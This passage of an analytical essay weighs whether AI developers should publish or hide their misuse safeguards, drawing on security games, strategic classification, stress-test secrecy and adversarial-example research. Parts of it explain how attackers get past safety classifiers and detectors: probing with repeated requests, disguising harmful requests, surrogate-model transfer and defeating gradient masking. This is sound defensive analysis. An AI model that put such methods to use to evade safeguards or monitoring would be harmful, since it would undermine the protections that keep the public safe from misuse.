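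Even this gain depends on the attacker being naive. An attacker who doesn't know the developer's plan can still reason that A is the obvious thing to check, and so try A one time in three and B two times in three. This attacker gains 4/3 on average whatever the developer does. If the developer always checks A, the attempts on B gain 2 two-thirds of the time, and if it always checks B, the attempts on A gain 4 one-third of the time. A secret plan therefore does no better than the published odds against a competent attacker.

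A developer in this position can publish the odds but should hide the result of the draw. Checking A two-thirds of the time remains the best plan as long as attackers see the result less than half the time. If they see it more often than that, the developer should check A every time.

Publishing the odds can also reduce the harm if the two sides value the targets differently. Suppose an unchecked attack of type A does 10 units of harm to the public and one of type B does only 1, while the attacker's gains stay at 4 and 2. In simultaneous play, the developer still checks A two-thirds of the time, the attacker tries A about one time in eleven, and the average harm is about 0.91. If the developer instead publishes odds slightly above two-thirds, the attacker can see that B is the better choice and always takes it. The average harm falls to about 0.67 because the attacker knows the odds, even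 though the developer checks almost exactly as before.

### When the defender can't tell who is watching

A real defender usually doesn't know whether the attacker has seen its mixed strategy, the probabilities with which it chooses each defence. Korzhyk and colleagues model this by letting the attacker observe the mixed strategy with probability p_obs and otherwise see nothing. They show that the model gives the Stackelberg solution when p_obs is 1 and a Nash equilibrium when it is 0. When p_obs is between 0 and 1, the defender's best strategy may differ from both.

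Often the defender doesn't need to know p_obs, the probability that the attacker observes its strategy. If the Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy, it remains an equilibrium strategy at every value of p_obs. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that the two coincide when the attacker strikes one target and the guards are flexible, in the sense that a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of it. Airport checkpoints meet this condition, but air marshals don't because they must fly complete tours that bring them home. The researchers also generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings. With a single attack, the two strategies differed in fewer than 6% of games, even where guards weren't flexible.

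The agreement breaks down when an attacker can strike several targets at once. In one of their examples there are three targets, one guard and two simultaneous attacks. The first target is the most valuable to the defender, but a guard there only reduces the loss from an attack from 11 to 10. At each of the other two, a guard reduces the loss from 3 to zero. If the attacker can't see the odds that each target is guarded, the defender has no reason to guard the first target, so the attacker always strikes it and the average loss is 12.5. If the attacker can see the odds, the defender guards the first target two-thirds of the time, the attacker strikes the other two instead, and the average loss is 5. Guarding the first target works almost entirely by deterrence, which requires the attacker to know about it.

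Groups that misuse AI with thousands of accounts are more like this attacker than like a single person approaching an airport. For some safeguards, then, the developer probably has to ask how likely attackers are to see the odds, a question the theory doesn't answer in general. Korzhyk and colleagues offered their model of p_obs as a starting point for later research.

Attackers may also see the defence unclearly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the second player observes eliminates the advantage of moving first. Suppose the attacker is certain that a guard will stand at the north gate. The attacker will then dismiss any report of the guard at the south gate as a mistake. Since reports don't affect what the attacker does, the defender may as well put the guard wherever is best at the time, so the commitment to the north gate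 isn't believable.

Bagwell's argument depends on the attacker being certain of the defender's choice. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) shows that his game always has another equilibrium, in mixed strategies, which stays close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. An attacker who isn't certain of the defender's choice has a reason to take the signal seriously. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 2000) tested four versions of a similar game with real people, varying how reliable the signal was, and found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

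The cost of observing the leader's action may matter more than noise in the observation. In *The Fragility of Commitment*, Morgan and Vardy (2013) showed that in many standard games, a small observation cost is enough to reduce the payoffs to those of a game in which nobody can observe the action. A follower who is sure what the leader will do has no reason to pay to check, and without that check the leader has no reason to keep its promise. This result is also sensitive to the details of the game. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) studied a contest in which the second player buys a more or less precise signal, and found a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

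These papers differ on how fragile commitment is, but it is fairly safe to conclude from all of them that a developer that wants to deter attackers should make its checking rate easy to find and hard to misread. It could, for instance, publish the rate and have an outside auditor confirm it, instead of leaving attackers to infer it from scattered blocks and bans.

### Visible guards, invisible guards and leaks

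An attacker may see some of a defender's actions perfectly and others not at all, as with uniformed and undercover police officers. In *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, Conitzer (2016) groups together the defender's actions that look the same from outside. The defender can build a reputation for how often it acts from each group, but not for which action it chooses within a group, because nobody will believe it chooses one action when another that is better for it looks identical.

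Conitzer works through a game with four actions for the leader.

| | Follower plays A | Follower plays B |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| b | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| c | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| d | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

With no commitment, the leader plays a, the follower replies with B, and the leader gets 2. With full commitment, the leader plays a and b equally often, the follower is willing to play A, and the leader gets 6.5. If the follower can't tell a from b, or c from d, the leader can no longer credibly promise b, because a always gives it a higher payoff. It can still build a reputation for playing c or d half the time. The best it can do is play a and d equally often while the follower mixes A and B equally, which gives the leader 3.5.

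Partial visibility was therefore worth something in this game, though much less than full visibility. In other games, a small change in what the follower can see can change the value of commitment sharply. Conitzer constructs games with payoffs between 0 and 1 in which full commitment is worth almost 1 to the leader, but making any two actions look alike reduces that to almost 0. In other games, the leader gets nothing if all its actions look alike and almost 1 as soon as the follower can tell any of them apart. In randomly generated games, most of the value of commitment came from splitting the actions from one group that looked alike into two, although these simulations also gave the leader a trusted mediator that sent private signals to both players.

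Attackers can see when an AI developer's safeguards block them, but not what happens to a flagged conversation afterwards. A developer may announce that staff read 5% of flagged conversations, but attackers can't distinguish this from reading none, which is cheaper. On Conitzer's reasoning, attackers should believe the announcement only if reading the conversations is in the developer's own interest or someone independent checks that staff do so.

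Leaks cause a different problem, since seeing one guard can reveal where the others are. In *Security Games with Information Leakage*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015) assume that the attacker knows how likely each target is to be guarded and may also learn whether one particular target has a guard that day. Their example has four targets and two guards. An attack on target 1 or 2 gives the defender 1 if the target is guarded and −2 if it is not. For target 3 or 4, the payoffs are 2 and −1. Without a leak, the defender does best by guarding targets 1 and 2 two-thirds of the time each and targets 3 and 4 one-third of the time each, for an average payoff of 0.

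The simplest way to achieve those odds is to guard targets 1 and 2 together two-thirds of the time and targets 3 and 4 together otherwise. If target 1's status leaks, the defender's average payoff falls to −4/3, because an attacker who sees a guard there knows that targets 3 and 4 are open, and one who sees no guard attacks target 1. Spreading the same odds over all six possible pairs raises the payoff to −8/9, because the attacker learns less about the other targets from the leak. The best plan changes the odds. It always guards target 1, so the attacker learns nothing from the leak, and sends the other guard to target 2 with probability 5/9 and to targets 3 and 4 with probability 2/9 each. The average payoff is then −1/3.

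Xu and colleagues prove that the central step in the standard method for finding the best plan is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly, but the step becomes manageable when only a few targets can leak. They tested their methods on payoffs from Los Angeles airport and on simulated games with 20 targets and 10 guards. Planning for the leak reduced the damage it did by roughly half in the simulated games and by about a third with the airport's payoffs. When any target could leak, some quick methods that just made the arrangements as unpredictable as possible did almost as well.

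A developer could apply the same idea to its own checks. If it always switches its deep checks for biology and chemistry on and off together, a user who notices whether one is on also learns whether the other is. Randomizing each check separately keeps the published odds for each the same, but the user learns less from each observation.

### Attackers who have watched for only a while

Attackers who watch a defence from outside see only a sample of the defender's random choices and have to estimate the probabilities behind them, which people don't do very well. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, developed defensive strategies for attackers who make predictable mistakes. One is anchoring bias, in which people start by treating all options as equally likely and revise that belief too slowly as they see more evidence. Korzhyk and colleagues, describing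 earlier experiments by the same group, report that a strategy designed for attackers with this bias did best against human players who had limited observations.

In the two-type example, suppose an attacker's belief is halfway between the true odds and an even split. If the developer checks A 82% of the time, the attacker believes the figure is 66%. A then looks slightly better than B, so the attacker goes for A and gains only 0.72 on average, well below 4/3. But an attacker who has watched long enough to learn the true figure goes for B and gains 1.64. Exploiting a poorly informed attacker therefore makes the defence weaker against a well-informed one, and the developer can't easily tell when an attacker has become well informed.

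Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, asked how much a defender gives up by ignoring all this and planning as if the attacker knew the odds perfectly. They scale the defender's payoffs to lie between −1 and 1. Let m be the number of guards, d the most targets that one guard can cover, and k the number of draws that the attacker has seen. In any zero-sum security game, the payoff that the defender forgoes is at most on the order of

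√(ln(mdk) / k)

After k draws, the attacker's estimate of how often a guard covers a given target is very probably close to the truth, and it gets closer as k grows. The proof needs this to hold only for the mdk + 1 most attractive targets. In k draws the attacker can have seen guards at no more than mdk different targets, so at least one of these mdk + 1 must look completely unguarded, and the attacker will never choose a target less attractive than that one. The defender can therefore ignore the rest, which is why the total number of targets doesn't appear in the formula.

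The steps of the proof also imply that, with one guard covering one target at a time, the defender gives up at most about 0.45 after 100 observations, 0.17 after 1,000 and 0.06 after 10,000, out of a possible range of 2. The actual loss may be much lower. The cautious defender also never gets less on average than it planned for, because in a zero-sum game an attacker who misjudges the odds cannot do better than one who knows them.

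The limit for 100 observations isn't very reassuring, and Blum and colleagues show that secrecy can help the defender a lot when the attacker has seen only a few draws. A defender with many guards can prepare 2k arrangements such that any k of them leave at least one target uncovered. An attacker who has watched k draws sees a target that looks permanently open, strikes it, and meets a guard half the time. If there are so many targets that the guards could otherwise cover only a tiny share of them, this gains the defender nearly half a point. But the number of targets the defender must be able to cover at once grows fast, from 126 against an attacker who has seen five draws to over 92,000 against one who has seen ten.

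In these games, hiding the odds helps the defender most against an attacker who has only just arrived. To gain this benefit, the defender would have to know how many draws each attacker has seen and recalculate as the number grew. An attacker who can send thousands of requests to a chatbot could soon reach the point where hiding the odds is worth little, provided that each request shows how the developer has arranged its checks.

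The result fails when the game isn't zero-sum. Blum and colleagues give an example with two targets that the attacker values equally, while the defender would much rather see an attack on the first. Guarding both equally is the best plan against an attacker who knows the odds exactly and breaks ties in the defender's favour. An attacker working from a sample will instead pick whichever target was guarded less often in that sample, and the defender does about half a point worse than against the fully informed attacker. The defender doesn't need secrecy to fix this, because guarding the second target very slightly more often steers an attacker who watches for long enough towards the first.

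### Hiding how many guards there are

Defenders can also hide their strength. Guo, An and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, consider a police station that protects three districts and is equally likely to have one patrol or two on any given day. If no patrol meets an attack, the police lose 12 in district A or B and 2 in district C, and the attacker gains the same amount. If a patrol meets the attack, neither side gains or loses anything.

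If the police show their full strength and commit to visible odds of covering each area, they lose 6 on average on a one-patrol day, because a single patrol can cover A and B only half the time each. On a two-patrol day they cover A and B seven-eighths of the time each and C one-quarter of the time, and lose 1.5 on average. Suppose instead that one patrol wears plain clothes on two-patrol days. The attacker then always sees a single patrol and can't tell which kind of day it is. The attacker still prefers A or B, where the expected gain is 3, to C, where it is 2. So on two-patrol days the police can put one patrol in A and one in B and lose nothing, and on one-patrol days they lose no more than before.

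Guo and colleagues assume that attackers know how often the police have two patrols and correctly infer that one of the two may be in disguise. Secrecy still helps because the police know how many patrols they have on a given day and the attackers don't, so the number of patrols works like another hidden draw. In the model, the police can hide a patrol but can't pretend to have more patrols than they do.

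Guo and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games this kind of secrecy is always at least as good for the defender as open commitment. Open commitment can be better when the two sides' interests are less directly opposed. For example, if the police gain 8 from catching someone in district C, they do better on two-patrol days by showing their strength. The attacker sees the odds and chooses C, which earns the police 0.5 on average instead of 0. Guo and colleagues also generated random games in which a parameter ranged from 0 (unrelated interests) to 1 (exactly opposed interests). Secrecy did better than open commitment above about 0.93.

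Whether a developer should hide or disclose part of its defence depends on how closely its losses match the attacker's gains. Someone seeking help with a weapon and a developer trying to prevent it have almost directly opposed interests. That makes the game close to zero-sum and favours hiding how many reviewers are on duty. With spam, the developer might care mainly about pushing the sender elsewhere, and a visible defence could do that better.

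### What fails to carry over to AI

All these models start from a list of targets. An airport operator knows how many terminals it has, but for an AI developer, a new kind of jailbreak is in effect a target missing from the list. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment Without Regrets*, observe that deployed security games need a lot of information about potential attackers. They propose algorithms that learn from each attack and adjust the probability of defending each target. This deals with uncertainty about which attackers will come, but the defender still has to know the targets in advance.

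The payoffs are just as uncertain. In the two-type example, suppose the developer estimates that an attack on A is worth 4 to the attacker, but it is actually worth 8. Checking A two-thirds of the time then lets the attacker gain about 2.67, whereas checking it 80% of the time, the best rate, would limit the gain to 1.6. *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2014) shows how a defender can learn an attacker's priorities by varying how often it defends each target and watching which ones the attacker chooses. A developer could perhaps do this with spam, which is frequent and often detected, but not with biological weapons, where it hopes never to observe a successful attack. An attacker who knows that the defender is learning can also choose targets to mislead it. These games also leave out honest users, who lose from false positives and may change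 what they ask once they know the rules.

The most basic mismatch between these games and AI safeguards is that a safety classifier with fixed weights and a fixed threshold usually gives the same answer to the same request. When it does, the probability of blocking a given request is either 0 or 1, so publishing the probabilities means little and the defender has no random draw to hide. Attackers can find the gaps by sending requests.

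A developer could add randomness by running its deepest check on only some requests, but attackers can try again. If the check blocks an attack two-thirds of the time and the developer makes a new random choice for each request, someone who sends the same request five times has about an 87% chance of getting through at least once. A blocked request has little consequence for the attacker, whereas a failed attempt at an airport usually ends in arrest.

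Random checks suit monitoring after the model has answered much better, because attackers don't see which conversations reviewers have read. They also suit misuse that takes many steps. If a developer announces that it reviews a random 10% of conversations on a sensitive subject, and an attacker needs 40 such conversations, reviewers have about a 98.5% chance of seeing at least one, even though the attacker knows the odds. For this to work, reviewers must still be able to recognise the misuse from a single conversation, and the attacker must be unable to spread the work over accounts that nobody can connect.

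## How honest users respond to hidden rules

Security games have only a defender and an attacker, but most people who send requests to an AI model are neither. When a classifier blocks a biologist's question, the biologist can rephrase it, explain its purpose or give up, but has to guess what caused the block. Hiding the rule makes guessing harder for the biologist as well as for attackers.

Researchers study this problem as strategic classification. In the standard version, a Stackelberg game that Moritz Hardt and colleagues set out in 2016, a firm first announces a rule for accepting or rejecting people, who then change what they submit if acceptance is worth the money or effort. Some people do this to deceive, such as a loan applicant who opens extra credit cards to look like a safer borrower. Others do qualify and change their submission only to show it.

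### Clarifying and disguising

Suppose an answer is worth 3 points to an honest user, and clarifying a blocked request takes 1 point of effort. An answer is worth 5 points to an attacker, and disguising a request takes 4 points of effort. If the developer publishes its rule, both know exactly what to change. The honest user would gain 2 points overall and the attacker 1, so both revise their requests and get through.

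If the rule is hidden, the honest user and the attacker might each expect a one-in-four chance of success. Clarifying then gains the honest user 0.75 on average but takes effort valued at 1, while disguise gains the attacker 1.25 on average but takes effort valued at 4. Neither tries, so the developer stops the attacker but also loses the honest user.

If disguise reduces an attacker's gain by 6, it isn't worthwhile even for an attacker who knows the rule perfectly. Publishing the rule then lets the honest user through and still keeps the attacker out.

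Someone who gains g from success and must spend effort c to try will do so only if the chance of success is above c/g. This threshold is 1/3 for the honest user, whose effort goes into clarifying. For the attacker, whose effort goes into disguise, it is 4/5 when c is 4 and more than 1 when c is 6. If the developer publishes the whole rule, the honest user will try and the attacker won't, provided that c is less than g for the honest user and greater than g for the attacker. When the attacker's c is 4, the developer can still get this result by revealing just enough of the rule to give both a chance of success between 1/3 and 4/5.

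| Cost of disguise | Rule published, success certain | Part published, one chance in two | Rule hidden, one chance in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Honest user only | Honest user only | Nobody |
| 4 | Both | Honest user only | Nobody |
| 1 | Both | Both | Attacker only |

Secrecy works worst in the bottom row. When disguising a request is as easy as clarifying it, the hidden rule deters only honest users, because attackers have more to gain and keep trying.

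### The price of opacity

People can often learn something about a hidden rule from what happened to others. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) assume that each person sees a sample of past applicants and decisions, infers a rule from it, and responds to the inferred rule. The firm designed its real rule for people who know it exactly. Everyone, including the firm, knows how hard it is to change a submission. They define the "price of opacity" as the firm's error rate when people respond to their inferred rules minus its error rate when people respond to the real one.

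Hiding a rule can lead to many more mistakes than publishing it, even when people guess the rule well. Suppose scores follow a standard bell curve, everyone who scores above 0 truly qualifies, and people will make the effort to raise their score by up to 2 points. A firm that publishes its rule can set the pass mark at 2. Every qualified person then reaches it, nobody else finds it worth the effort, and the firm makes no mistakes.

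Suppose the firm hides the mark and people believe it is 1.95. Qualified people who start below 1.95 raise their scores to exactly 1.95 and fail, so the firm wrongly rejects about 48% of all applicants, even though only about 0.3% start between 1.95 and the real mark. If people had believed the mark was 2.05, only those who started between 0 and 0.05, about 2% of applicants, would have given up. In simulations with a similar set-up, Ghalme and colleagues found that hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 50 percentage points when people had seen only a few decisions, and still by about 30 points when they had seen a hundred.

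In this model, everyone whose result changes because of secrecy goes from accepted to rejected. Secrecy therefore helps only if enough of those people were unqualified. Suppose the published rule makes mistakes on 5% of applicants and hiding it changes the result for 12%. At most 5 of those 12 points can be corrected mistakes, so at least 7 are new ones, and the error rate rises by at least 2 points. Ghalme and colleagues call this increase the price of opacity, and prove that it is positive whenever the share of applicants whose result changes is more than twice the published rule's error rate.

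They also simulated applicants' responses using 20,222 real loan requests from Prosper, a lending website. Hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few decisions and by about 4 points after they had seen 4,096. When applicants had little information, the hidden rule rejected roughly half of the qualified applicants whom the open rule would have accepted. One simulated applicant would have got a loan by reporting the truth, but nearly all of that person's contacts had been refused, and the changes the applicant made in response led to a refusal.

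These results don't show that secrecy always raises the error rate. Ghalme and colleagues also constructed a population for which the hidden rule consistently produced a lower error rate. Part of the firm's difficulty is that it can't predict what people will wrongly believe about the rule. If it could, it would design the rule to account for those beliefs.

In the loan simulation, secrecy also did more harm to applicants with few contacts. This is worrying for AI misuse, because organised attackers can pool what they learn, while a chemist can learn almost nothing from one blocked question. If the attacker in the first example has raised its chance of success to 90% and the honest user's is still 25%, disguise is worth 4 units of effort to the attacker, but clarifying isn't worth 1 unit to the honest user.

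### Releasing part of a rule

A firm can also publish part of its rule, as when an employer tells candidates that an interview will cover lists and binary trees. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024) assume that everyone starts with the same beliefs about which rule the firm might be using. The firm may rule out some rules but can't lie by ruling out the real one. People then weigh their chance of passing against what changing would require.

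In one example, an unqualified person has a score of 0 and a qualified person has a score of 0.4. Each gains 1 from passing and loses an amount equal to any increase in their score. The real pass mark is 0.5, but both people assign a 20% probability to 0.1, 10% to 0.5 and 70% to 0.7. If the firm says nothing about the mark, both raise their scores to 0.7 to be safe. If it publishes the mark, both raise their scores to 0.5. Both people pass in either case.

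Suppose the firm reveals only that the mark isn't 0.7. People then think it is 0.1 with probability 2/3 and 0.5 with probability 1/3. The unqualified person expects to gain about 0.57 by aiming for 0.1 and 0.5 by aiming for 0.5, so they aim for 0.1 and fail because the mark is 0.5. The qualified person is already above 0.1 and gives up another 0.1 to be certain of passing. Partial disclosure therefore separates the two people, which neither silence nor full disclosure could do.

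Partial disclosure works by leaving the unqualified person with a mistaken belief, so the firm must know what people believe to choose what to reveal. Even with that knowledge, finding the best disclosure is NP-hard for arbitrary beliefs, though Cohen and colleagues give a fast method for cases where people consider every rule still possible after the disclosure equally likely.

For rules that consist of a single pass mark, they also prove two results that don't depend on the details of people's beliefs. Publishing the whole rule always minimizes rejections of qualified people, because anyone who would make the effort under uncertainty would also make it when sure of success. Keeping the rule secret never admits more unqualified people than publishing it in full. A developer that cares only about serving honest users should therefore publish the whole rule. If it cares only about stopping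 attackers, it should prefer silence to full disclosure, though partial disclosure may work better than either.

*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) assumes less about people's beliefs than earlier work. In its model, the firm publishes a set of possible rules, and people change their submissions only if they can satisfy all of them without too much effort. For example, an employer might announce that the interview will test either problem-solving or algorithms. Candidates who are strong in both have little to do, while those who are strong in only one may find it too much work to prepare for the other. Hikri and Rosenfeld conclude that a moderate amount of ambiguity works best. Adding possible rules to the set can only raise the effort qualified people need to be sure of acceptance, unless the firm also changes the rule itself. They find that ambiguity about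 the pass mark alone has only a limited effect, which suggests that hiding a classifier's threshold may achieve less than hiding what it looks for.

The assumption that people prepare for the worst case fits a company that needs its product to work every time, but it fits an attacker poorly, because someone who loses little from a blocked request is willing to take a chance.

Rules also change over time, and people may still be responding to old ones. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) considers people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of earlier ones. Secrecy can then multiply the bound on the decision-maker's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ is between 0 and 1 and governs the weighting. At γ = 0.9, the bound is ten times larger. The bound describes the worst case, so secrecy may typically add far fewer mistakes.

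### Secret models in bank stress tests

The strongest theoretical case for hiding a rule from mostly legitimate users comes from banking. Regulators run stress tests to estimate whether large banks would have enough capital in a severe recession. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2023) ask whether regulators should show banks the models behind these estimates.

In their model, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows how the risky asset would perform in a crisis, while the regulator has only a rough estimate. The bank always prefers to hold the risky asset, but society benefits only if the asset is good enough. A bank that chooses the risky asset keeps it if the regulator's estimate is above a pass mark, and otherwise has to give it up and pay a penalty.

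If the regulator reveals its estimate, the bank buys the risky asset whenever the estimate is high enough to pass, even if it knows the asset is bad. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank has to rely on its own knowledge. A bank that would gain 2 from the asset and lose 6 by failing will invest only if it is at least 75% sure of passing. Because better assets are more likely to pass, secrecy deters investment in the worst ones first, but it can also deter banks from buying some that society would want them to hold.

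Leitner and Williams prove that secrecy beats full disclosure if the regulator can set the pass mark freely, because the regulator can then make the test easier until banks are no longer too cautious. Partial disclosure can be better still. For example, when banks have a strong appetite for risk, it can help to tell a bank when its estimate is comfortably above the pass mark and otherwise say only that it isn't.

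An AI developer could similarly combine a hidden classifier with a more lenient threshold. Anthropic used the same logic in June 2026 when it argued that an invisible safeguard can block fewer harmless requests. But the theorem requires the regulator's estimate to be higher, on average, for better assets. An honest user can be confident about a hidden classifier only if it usually distinguishes harmless requests from harmful ones, and a classifier with a wide safety margin does so less reliably.

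The result can also reverse when the same pass mark applies to very different banks. In an appendix to the working paper, Leitner and Williams (2020) consider an extreme case in which half the banks lose nothing by failing and the other half lose an enormous amount. Under secrecy, the first half always invest and the second half never do, whatever the pass mark. Disclosure is then better, provided it works reasonably well to begin with. Users of AI models may differ similarly. An attacker with a disposable account loses little from a block, while a hospital that has built software on the model could lose a working service. False positives on Fable 5 drew complaints in 2026, and users who depend on a model have the most reason to avoid anything that might trigger a false positive.

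US regulators have meanwhile moved towards disclosure. On 30 September 2026, the Federal Reserve Board (2026) finalised changes meant to make its stress test more transparent. The board will ask for public comment on its scenarios and models every year (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Banking groups had sued for more transparency in December 2024, and the lone dissenter in the 6–1 vote, Michael Barr, warned that the changes would significantly weaken the test (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). It is too early to tell whether banks will game the new test more.

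### What is different about AI misuse

For AI, the most doubtful assumption is that the developer knows the cost of disguising a harmful request. In Ghalme's model everyone knows the cost of every change, and in Cohen's the cost is the distance between two scores. Nobody has a comparable measure for harmful requests. The cost varies between attackers, and it can fall sharply when someone posts a working jailbreak that others can copy. In the first example, publishing is safe when the cost is 6 and unsafe when it is 4, and a developer could easily misjudge the cost by that much. Hikri and Rosenfeld list several attempts to design rules when costs are unknown, some of which learn from how people respond over many rounds. Such learning, like learning an attacker's priorities in a security game, is better suited to spam than to weapons.

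Disguising a request may also make the answer less useful, an effect these models don't include. If asking indirectly reduces the answer's value to an attacker from 5 to 2.5, a disguise that takes effort equivalent to 4 is no longer worthwhile, even under a published rule. This would strengthen the case for publishing.

Accuracy is a poor goal when one kind of error does much more harm than the other. Suppose there are 10,000 honest users for every attacker, and disguise lowers an attacker's payoff by 4. Publishing the rule benefits each honest user by 2, for a total of 20,000, so it is worthwhile only if one successful attack does less harm than that. Most spam would probably do less harm, but a biological weapon would clearly do more.

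The examples also assume that each person gets only one attempt. Suppose instead that people can retry, and that there are four equally likely ways to word a request, with each refusal ruling one out. Finding the right wording then takes 2.5 attempts on average. At 1 unit of effort per attempt, an honest user spends 2.5 units for a gain of 3, so persisting is just worthwhile. An attacker who needs 4 units of effort for each disguise would spend 10 for a gain of 5, but one who needs only 1 unit would spend 2.5. Easy disguise therefore weakens secrecy even more when people can retry.

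Honest users need a way to clarify their purpose that attackers can't easily imitate. Anyone can type that they work on vaccines, so a published rule that accepts this explanation would let attackers through as easily as honest users. A real laboratory can prove its identity and record much more easily than an impostor can fake them. Publishing the requirements for a verified exemption is therefore much less risky than publishing the wording that gets a request past a classifier.

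## Experiments that vary what the attacker knows

A developer deciding whether to publish a rule must estimate how much attackers would gain from reading it. Theoretical models mostly take that gain as given, but researchers can measure it by keeping a defence fixed, giving attackers different amounts of information about it, and comparing how often they succeed. Suppose an attacker who knows nothing about the defence succeeds 10% of the time and one who knows everything succeeds 90% of the time. Secrecy then lowers the success rate by up to 80 percentage points, for as long as it lasts. If both attackers succeed 90% of the time, hiding the defence achieves nothing. The developer can safely publish it if both succeed only 10% of the time.

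Most of these experiments come from image recognition. In 2013, researchers showed that they could make a neural network mislabel a picture by altering it too slightly for people to notice. They called the altered picture an adversarial example. Defending against adversarial examples is much the same problem as defending a safety classifier against jailbreaks, because in both cases a trained system makes errors nobody can list in advance.

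### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

By 2017 several groups had built detectors meant to spot adversarial examples before they reached the main classifier. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of them against attackers with three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know a detector exists. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and training method, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the trained detector, including all its parameters.

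The clearest comparison uses a detector, designed by Kathrin Grosse and colleagues, that was trained to recognise adversarial versions of handwritten digits. To test an attacker with limited knowledge, Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained the defender's system on one half and gave the attacker a copy trained on the other.

| What the attacker knows | Attacks that succeed | Average change to the image |
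|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the detector | Under 2% | 2.05 |
| Its type and training method | 98% | 5.3 |
| Everything | 100% | 2.26 |

Nearly all of the large difference between the top and bottom rows comes from the attacker not knowing that the detector exists. Hiding the parameters from an attacker who knows the detector's type lowers the success rate by only two points. It also forces the attacker to change the image more than twice as much, but an attacker working from a copy needed almost as large a change (5.1) when there was no detector.

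A safeguard that blocks requests can't keep an attacker unaware of it for long, because the first refusal shows that it exists. Monitoring that runs after the model answers has a better chance of going unnoticed.

Many of the other detectors had less protection to lose if attackers learned about them. Six of the ten were much weaker than their designers believed, even against attackers who didn't know about them. One caught 81% of adversarial examples but also flagged 28% of ordinary images. Against attackers with perfect knowledge, five detectors added no protection, three added a little and two helped only on simple images. The detector that did best on digits measured how unusual an image looked to the classifier. It forced a fully informed attacker to make changes of 3.81 on average, large enough for people to start noticing them. An attacker who had only 5% of the training data did just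 as well.

### When a fully informed attack fails

Knowing everything about a defence doesn't guarantee a good attack on it. One of the ten detectors added randomness to the network, and it still caught 60% of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's first attack with perfect knowledge. They had to change their method to defeat it. If they had stopped at the first attempt, they would have concluded that this detector could safely be made public.

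The usual cause of this mistake is gradient masking. An attacker who has a network's weights can calculate its gradient, which shows how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the network's answer. The attacker changes the pixels in the most harmful direction, recalculates and repeats. Some defences make the gradient useless, for example by adding random noise or a processing step that has no gradient. The attack then stalls because the gradient no longer leads to the network's errors, although there are as many as before. Gradient masking is therefore a kind of obscurity that works even against an attacker who has the weights.

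*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued that their defences resisted attackers with full knowledge. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. Attacks that approximated the missing gradients defeated six of these completely and one partially. Used alone, the six classified fewer than 10% of the altered images correctly. One of the two defences that didn't mask gradients still classified 47% correctly. Its designers had trained it on adversarial examples, so attackers had fewer errors to find.

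They also listed signs of masking. The most useful one here is a less informed attack succeeding more often than a fully informed one. An attacker who knows everything can always ignore some of it and use the simpler attack, so extra knowledge should never lower the success rate. If it appears to, the tester has probably chosen a poor attack for the informed case.

Several of the same researchers turned this experience into guidelines in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019). They advise researchers to assume, following Kerckhoffs, that the attacker has complete knowledge of how a defence works, and to test every defence against attacks designed specifically for it. They see no justification for studying zero-knowledge attackers. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 paper had included such attackers only to show that some defences failed even against them. According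 to the guidelines, Carlini and Wagner regretted not making this explicit and discouraged researchers from citing the paper to support such tests.

The guidelines allow a defender to keep a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker who sends requests to the system can't extract any information about it. Random numbers drawn separately for each input qualify, but a fixed random number added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. A safety classifier's threshold is easy to replace but probably fails the second condition, since every block or pass reveals a little about where the threshold lies.

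Assuming that the attacker has full knowledge of a defence is right for testing whether the defence is sound. It is less helpful for measuring what secrecy adds, because that requires testing an uninformed attacker too. The guidelines discouraged this comparison, so there is less careful evidence on the value of secrecy.

### Why a copy is often good enough

The limited-knowledge attacker in the table succeeded 98% of the time with a surrogate. This works because, as Papernot noted, different models tend to make many of the same mistakes, so an input that fools one often fools another, which researchers call transfer. Transfer is more likely if the attacker builds several different surrogate copies and keeps only the inputs that fool most of them, because an error shared by many models is less likely to be specific to one.

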